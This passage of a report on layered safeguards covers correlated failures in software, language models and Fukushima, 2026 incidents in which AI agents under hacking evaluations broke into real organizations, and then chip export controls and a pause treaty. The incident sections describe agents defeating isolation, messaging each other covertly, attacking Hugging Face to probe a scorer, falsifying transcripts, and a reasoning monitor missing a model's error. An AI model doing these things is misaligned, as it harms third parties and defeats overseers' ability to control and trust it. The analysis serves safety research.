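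In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is not enough, because voting fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, whatever the reasons. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs triggered them. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined those faults in detail. Knight and Leveson also noted in their reply that the published UCLA results included no test of independence, and that the failure rates UCLA did report were higher than those of the 27 programs.

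The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a later experiment led by NASA. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics belonged to the research group. Single programs failed on about 6,000 tests in a million, and groups of three that voted failed on about 200. Voting again greatly reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

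Avizienis may still have been right that a better process would reduce shared failures. Showing this would take a controlled comparison of two processes on the same task, and Knight and Leveson knew of none. They also limited their claim to one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They did not say people should never use N-version programming.

Experiments of this kind can reject independence much more easily than they can confirm it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot establish independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. Checking a claim of one joint failure in a billion hours, for example, would take a single test machine more than 100,000 years. A company that says its AI safeguards will almost never fail together faces the same difficulty,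 and its safeguards change every few months.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models can now write extra versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. Developers also use one model to grade or monitor another. Both uses work better if models make different mistakes.

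Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of multiple-choice results and a résumé-screening task. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that accurate models wouldn't look similar just because they are usually right. On one of the sets, models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

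Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture. It was also much higher between accurate models, even when they shared neither. Better models therefore seem to be converging on the same errors, much as testing may have left Knight and Leveson's programs with the faults that several programmers shared.

Part of this pattern may be less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and good models are more likely to choose them. Also, where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

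An invented example shows why shared errors matter when one model checks another. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and the second raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the first's. If their errors are independent and the second picks its wrong answers at random from three, it misses 6.7% of the first model's errors (0.2 × 1/3). Now suppose that hard questions are hard for both, so that the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then misses 30% of the first model's errors, more than four times as many. Only the 60% comes from the measurements. How often both models get a question wrong is a separate source of joint failure from how often they then give the same wrong answer.

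More capable models can leave fewer errors uncaught even when the checker catches a smaller share of their errors. In the example, 6% of all answers are wrong and pass the check. If better models were wrong on only 5% of questions but the checker missed 60% of those errors, 3% of all answers would be wrong and pass. A developer who assumed that the checker still caught 70% of errors would expect only 1.5%.

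Grading has a related problem. If a developer uses one model's answers as the key for another, a mistake that both make is marked correct. In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed a more detailed measure of similarity and found that models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. A judge from another developer should help somewhat, but less as both developers' models become more accurate.

These studies used exam questions and hiring decisions, so they do not show how often two safety monitors miss the same harmful action. That rate could depend more on the information each monitor receives than on its knowledge.

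### One flood at Fukushima

Industrial accidents provide evidence of how whole systems of safeguards perform under real conditions. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high struck the plant. The ground around these reactors was 10 meters above sea level.

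The water disabled generators in the basements, the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling, and the switchgear that distributed electricity. It also disabled the batteries at two of the three reactors, and the fuel in all three melted.

The plant had some of the variety that engineers recommend. Two of its generators used air instead of seawater for cooling and stood in a separate building at ground level. They survived but could not supply power because the flood had ruined switchgear they needed. Another air-cooled generator, on higher ground, kept working, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6.

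The operator, TEPCO, could have known about this shared cause beforehand. It had designed the plant's defenses for waves of 5.7 meters. Its own calculations in 2008 gave a wave height of up to 15.7 meters, but it chose to study the risk further instead of building new defenses. The Onagawa plant was closer to the center of the earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 meters, but it stood nearly 14 meters above the sea, and its three reactors shut down safely. Height wasn't the only reason, since Onagawa also kept one of its power lines. But height protected every backup at once, which another basement generator at Fukushima would not have done.

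### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organizations. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. In capture the flag, a common kind of test, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text.

| Developer of the agents | Who supplied the test environment | How the agents reached the internet |
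|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (attack on Hugging Face) | OpenAI | They defeated the isolation controls |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular, a contractor | A misconfiguration left access open |
| OpenAI (a separate case) | Irregular | A misconfiguration left access open |
| Meta | Irregular | A misconfiguration left access open |

The largest case began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

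OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, and had network controls and security monitoring. But its decision to measure the models' full abilities removed three other safeguards at once: the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions that its products give to models, and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards".

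The remaining two layers, keeping the agents apart and keeping them offline, also depended on the same thing, an internal service that supplied the agents' software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used this service through a shared login. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could leave messages there for one another. Previously unknown flaws in the service also gave them a way to the internet.

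Faulty test questions gave many agents the same reason to break the rules. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed in their messages. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The models' training to stay within bounds was a safeguard, and it failed in hundreds of copies that faced the same problem.

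Monitoring raised alarms, but the people who received them did not stop the tests in time. In late May, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious scanning. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service, so they took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on July 7. Agents began using another way out the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

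OpenAI has since tested the missing safeguards on the same events. It reports that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a new test, adding the tools and instructions from ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These results suggest that the missing safeguards would have made a large difference, but OpenAI produced them after it knew what to look for, and METR did not set out to check its claims.

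Sources also disagree somewhat about how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. If agents could alter those logs, a monitor and a later investigation that both relied on them could fail together.

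### One contractor and one false assumption

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, which Anthropic carried out after OpenAI disclosed its incident. The review found that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of three organizations. A further search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same contractor, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

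That single false belief weakened several safeguards together. The isolation was missing, and neither company knew it. Anthropic said that testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have helped. These checks probably seemed less urgent because every target was supposed to be fictional. The models' own judgment was another safeguard, but the instructions misled them, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back.

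Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but later revised that view. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public package library after convincing itself, against considerable evidence, that the internet it could see was simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the false instruction might therefore not have been enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

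The assessment includes a small direct test of whether different safeguards would have failed together. Anthropic applied four kinds of monitor to its three main incidents:

- New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.
- Classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked all three incidents.
- Classifiers built to stop dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two.
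- Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward would have caught two, but missed the Mythos 5 incident.

In the incident that the last group missed, the model treated the environment as simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to do the same. This is a clear common-cause failure between a model and its checker. The first two kinds of monitor still worked, which supports Dung and Mai's preference for safeguards with different weaknesses. But three incidents are too few to estimate a rate.

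Irregular also worked for companies that compete with one another. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organizations during tests with the firm. OpenAI confirmed that a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's environments had given its models internet access, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that access was "unintentionally made available". Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by its evaluator, according to ComplexDiscovery, but had not released a full report. It is well established that the three companies shared a contractor, but not that a single wrong setting caused every case.

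That explanation has limits, because the attack on Hugging Face started in an environment that OpenAI ran itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's assessment does not cover that incident, so attributing it to Irregular without evidence would be wrong.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In those cases, one measure, verifying that the environments had no internet access, would have been enough to prevent the incidents. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. Containing them would have required isolating every system they could use.

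### Failures that another layer stopped

Some safeguards limited the damage after others had failed. The public library's security system removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but only after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Hugging Face's access controls blocked some of the agents' attempts to read stored secrets. Anthropic's third model identified its target as real and stopped its attack, but it continued in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck.

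In a later case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, according to a Bloomberg report that The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* relayed in Russian. Officials did not process the applications because all were incomplete, which means they were stopped by an ordinary clerical requirement that nobody had designed as protection against AI.

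A barrier can also work once and fail soon afterward. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route. This fits Delaney's argument that an intelligent adversary probes each layer for weak points. A log of blocked attempts may therefore contain the early stages of a successful attack.

Public records include few of the failures that another safeguard caught, because these rarely hurt anyone or make the news. Suppose a first safeguard fails 1,000 times and a second catches 990 of those failures. If the public hears about all ten complete failures but only ten of the catches, the second safeguard appears to fail half the time, when its real failure rate is 1%. Fukushima and the attack on Hugging Face are well known because so many layers failed, so neither is evidence of how often layers fail together in general.

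Complete failures can go unnoticed too, which makes safeguards look better than they are. The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's own first search missed the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Irregular's own account omitted the total number of incidents.

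Anthropic's first review found harmful intrusions in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is not the failure rate of the second layer, the models' restraint, because the isolation may have worked in many of those runs. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many runs had open internet access. Restraint failed half the time if 12 runs had open access, but only once in a thousand if 6,000 did.

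METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR wants investigations of such behavior to establish which safeguards were active at the time. If developers also reported the cases in which one safeguard failed and another held, outsiders could estimate how often the second fails when the first does.

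## Chip export controls in practice

Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are the largest attempt so far to control a physical input to AI, so they are the best evidence of how such controls work in practice.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Besides its monopoly on EUV machines, ASML ships about 90% of the next-best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so it prints coarser patterns. Immersion machines use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to make the patterns finer.

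TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and packages many of them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory.

Other bottlenecks get less attention. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, describes several, using industry data from about 2021:

| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Electrochemical coating tools | Deposit metal on the wafer | US, 100% |
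| Rapid thermal processing tools | Heat the wafer briefly at several steps | US, 90% |
| Resist processing tools | Coat the wafer with light-sensitive film | Japan, 96% |
| Advanced photomasks | Carry the circuit pattern that the light projects | Japan, 53%; US, 40%; Taiwan, 7% |
| Design software | Lays out the circuit | US, 96% |

A high market share does not guarantee a good chokepoint. China, Taiwan and South Korea all design chips despite the American lead in design software, and software is easier to transfer than machines. Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but these are relatively simple, and China already makes some. Lin considers rapid thermal processing tools a particularly significant chokepoint because several steps in making a chip depend on them.

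### From lithography machines to chips

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. The rule is easy to enforce because there is only one seller and each machine is about the size of a bus.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted AI chips themselves and many more of the tools for making them. A chip needed a license if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic performance as its best chips. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted those too in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

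Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, while much of inference depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, so the H20 was poor for training but good for running models. China bought about 1.5 million before BIS required a license for it in April 2025. Each rule set a technical limit to separate dangerous chips from acceptable ones, and Nvidia sold products that fell just below it.

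Controls on machines also depended on allies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to the full range of immersion and inspection tools until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines in the meantime. Chinese firms also stockpiled memory, and had more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by the time American restrictions on HBM took effect in December 2024, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. That was enough for one to two million chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

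In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H200 decisions of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. BIS had refused such sales by default, but under a rule published in January 2026 it reviews them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China can't reduce the supply to American customers or exceed half the quantity shipped to them. A US laboratory must test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

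By May 11, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 chips of this class, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report covered in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 production to equal about 880,000 H100s. If all the approved chips had arrived, one policy change would have supplied about as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce that year.

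The head of BIS told Congress in July that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also required its own import licenses. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, each of which had to keep most of its US-approved allotment outside mainland China.

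Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express relayed a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the quarter's sales had included all of those chips, they would have sold for only $4,000 each, so Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales in that quarter, or the count may be wrong.

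The American reviews may not have been thorough. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The New York Times found an empty building at the address of one approved buyer, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

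### Older machines and their maintenance

The EUV ban leaves China with immersion DUV machines, which can print finer patterns than their designers intended if a chipmaker splits each critical layer into two, three or four exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. By 2022, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometer chips made this way. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work. A commercial company would not normally accept such high costs and low yields, but SMIC and Huawei have been willing to do so to gain independence.

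Chinese buyers took about 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or roughly 90. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that these alone could support several million 7-nanometer-class wafers a year, though this assumes that each machine prints 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, or at most 720,000 a year. The difference suggests that SMIC's machines are not the main limit on its output.

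ASML's machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, often by ASML itself. Without this maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would worsen within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+ also reports that China's two largest memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would therefore affect Chinese chipmakers sooner than a ban on sales. Buyers could also import restricted parts through other countries, although assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying one.

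The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would address some of these gaps. The version introduced in April 2026 covered all immersion DUV machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced it with a narrower text that would require American agencies to identify key equipment, such as the light sources in DUV machines, and to press allies for matching controls on sales and servicing. Neither chamber had passed it by mid-October, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

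The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Washington could act anyway under its foreign direct product rules, through which it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, including ASML's machines. The American Enterprise Institute favors tighter controls but supports using this power only as a last resort because it would damage the alliance.

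### Smuggled and rented chips

A server full of AI chips is much easier to smuggle than a lithography machine. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China illegally by the end of 2025, using two methods. The first starts from indictments and news investigations into chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the quantities they handle. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

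Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but does not prove smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025, when BIS was blocking the H20. The stricter rule may have increased the incentive to evade it.

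Chinese companies could also rent chips without importing them. BIS had once advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything. In October 2023 it prohibited exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered rental. Data centers then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

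BIS (2026) introduced a rule to stop these arrangements, and it took effect on November 19. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a foreign data center now needs a license if the data center gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. It takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed the limit. The supplier must learn who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

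The rule also requires licenses for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The limit is low compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs. A company could rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centers, but it would need more than 130 of them to assemble 100,000 H100s. A more obvious gap is rental from data centers inside the United States, which the rule does not cover because nobody has exported those chips. A court might also reject the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a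 bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

### China's share of computing power

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies before the new rule, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
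| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk compares this total with a world stock of about 20 million, which gives China a share of 14%, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is similar, with about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. Rental was therefore the largest single source of China's total, and the controls hardly restricted it until November 2026.

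Chinese companies' chips also depended on foreign parts. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Huawei had evaded the controls to collect more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found TSMC logic and South Korean memory.

As those stocks run out, domestic production matters more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the rest would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's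 output in 2030 would reach only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

Memory is therefore a tighter constraint than lithography for now, although lithography has received more attention and governments controlled it first. China's lack of EUV lithography will probably matter more as its memory production grows. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC can compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect.

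These projections assume that controls stay roughly as they are, and they compare chips by their specifications. In practice, the gap could be narrower because Huawei leads in connecting thousands of chips, or wider because its software is weaker. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

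China does not yet make EUV machines for commercial use, and Epoch AI does not expect it to do so until after 2030. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. Chinese companies are further along with immersion DUV. SMIC has tested a domestic machine, and The Information reported in July 2026 that a Chinese company had begun manufacturing one, though analysts doubt that it can expand production quickly.

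### How a small model gap survives a large hardware gap

Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. An Epoch AI analysis from early 2026, based on an index of benchmark results, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

A country's total computing power doesn't reliably indicate the size of its largest training run. The chips physically in China have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, 18 times the upper end of Barnett's range for a frontier run, so one well-supplied developer can compete even while the country as a whole is short of chips. The shortage limits how many experiments developers can run and how many customers they can serve. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and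 Anthropic combined. Limited computing power is probably one of several reasons.

Followers also need less computation than leaders. They can read published research, study open models, train on a leading model's outputs and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. Better algorithms further shorten the time they take to catch up. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer with a third of the leader's computing power will reach that capability a year later. If it falls tenfold each year, the delay is less than six months.

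Finally, controls take years to affect models. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a reasoning system built on its V3 model. It had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which were legal to import until October 2023. Later rules may not have had their full effect yet.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so a seven-month gap does not show that they failed. But the controls seem to have reduced how much AI China can run more than they have reduced what its best models can do. If the main danger comes from what a single model can do, a large hardware gap protects much less than it appears to.

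### Denying a rival and limiting the world's total

The controls aim to keep advanced computing power from China. They do not aim to limit the world's total, since BIS describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

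By a rough calculation, denying chips to China has little effect on that total. If the controls removed all of China's 10% share, nobody else received the chips, and the world's stock doubled every nine months, the stock would reach any given size only about six weeks later. In reality, other customers would buy most of those chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the November rule would not affect the company's revenue because of the backlog of demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The conditions on H200 exports also protect the supply for American buyers.

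Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. In the invented fault tree, event A is the training of a far more capable model. Denying chips to every Chinese developer would make event A only slightly less likely, because American developers lead the field and would still have theirs.

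Denying China chips could still reduce risk indirectly. A secure lead might let American developers spend longer on safety without being overtaken, and an agreement to halt would be easier with fewer capable parties. It could also increase risk if the leader uses its advantage to move faster, or if China sees any proposal for joint limits as another attempt to hold it back. The export rules do not require American developers to spend their lead on safety, so evidence that China has fewer chips does not show that AI has become safer.

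To enforce the November rule, BIS needs suppliers to learn where chips are, who is using them and who owns those users. A government would need the same information about its own companies to check that they were complying with a worldwide limit.

### Time, bargaining power and retaliation

The case for controls is largely that they gain time. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, which supports McGuire's first claim.

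ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits on immersion machines would lead China to develop its own faster, and that they might slow China down but would not stop it. ASML has a large financial interest in the matter, since a complete ban on servicing in China could cut its revenue by 14% to 15%. But other evidence suggests he is partly right. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, and Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

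Export controls have probably strengthened China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips, while denying it the tools it needs to succeed. So far the lack of tools looks like much the larger effect, because Huawei can match only a small share of Nvidia's output. Relaxing the controls might not end the effort, since Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had allowed them. The harm from strengthening that effort could be greater in the long term. If China builds its own EUV industry, ASML will no longer be the only supplier, and any later attempt to limit world chip production will have to cover a Chinese supplier too.

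Controls can also give a government something to trade, but the H200 was a weak offer because China accepted few of the chips. China has chokepoints of its own. In 2023, shortly after the Dutch announced their machine controls, it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington announced its restrictions on memory. In October 2025, after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China greatly widened its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many kinds of machinery. Both governments suspended these two measures the following month. China has promised countermeasures to the November 2026 rule but has not specified them.

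China's retaliatory restrictions on mineral exports are a real drawback of chip controls, but not every restriction was a response to them. For example, China introduced its rare-earth licensing rules in April 2025 in response to American tariffs.

Cost alone does not support another objection, that chips matter less than electricity, which China can supply in abundance. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, according to Epoch AI. If the chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of power costs about $1,400, or 3.5% of the purchase price. Nvidia's chip also provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, so even free electricity would not make up the difference.

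The objection is stronger for inference that depends on memory bandwidth, where Epoch AI thinks the two chips may offer equal value for money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's older Ascend 910B also offered a third of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. Electricity could also become the limit in the United States if companies can't connect data centers to the grid quickly enough to use the chips they buy. But China's abundant power can't make up for chips that Huawei can't build because it lacks the memory.

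### Fabrication control so far

Control of fabrication has worked best where it was complete. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, which still has no commercial substitute after seven years. Where governments restricted only some machines, buyers or chips, Chinese companies bought whatever remained legal, and they stocked up when new rules were slow to arrive. Immersion DUV was an inferior substitute that kept production going, much as plain bearings were in wartime Germany.

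These leaks came mostly from the way governments wrote and timed the rules. They don't show that the supply chain lacks a chokepoint, but they also don't show that complete control would succeed, because nobody has cut off EUV and immersion machines, spare parts, servicing and memory at the same time. The estimate that Chinese yields would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers has never been tested in practice, and Chinese companies would have a strong reason to learn to do the maintenance themselves.

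The political record of chip export controls is less encouraging than the technical one. The EUV ban needed the agreement of one small ally, the Netherlands, and has lasted through several changes of government. Stricter controls on older machines would cost the Netherlands much more, and it has refused to accept them from Washington. The United States also reversed its position on the H20 within months and approved H200 sales to Chinese companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. A control that has to last for years would need more consistent political support.

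No government has restricted fabrication to limit the number of AI chips in the world. Doing so would mean halting production at TSMC and its competitors as well as SMIC. Even a complete halt would leave the existing 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

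## Feasibility studies of a verified pause

A halt in chip production would leave millions of AI chips in use, so a verified pause also has to govern how their owners use them. Aaron Scher of MIRI and his co-authors wrote one of the most detailed plans, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They consider a pause the only acceptable protection against AI systems that could permanently take power from humanity, and they would keep it in force until developers can build superintelligence safely.

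### The five parts of the Scher agreement

The agreement starts by banning anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, or from giving an existing model further training with more than 10^23. Inspectors monitor training above 10^22. The earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 100 days came to 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about 350 times the 10^24 limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the agreement with seven other proposals. The three that name a figure set their bans higher, at 10^25 or 10^27. A lower limit leaves more room for algorithmic progress but is harder to enforce.

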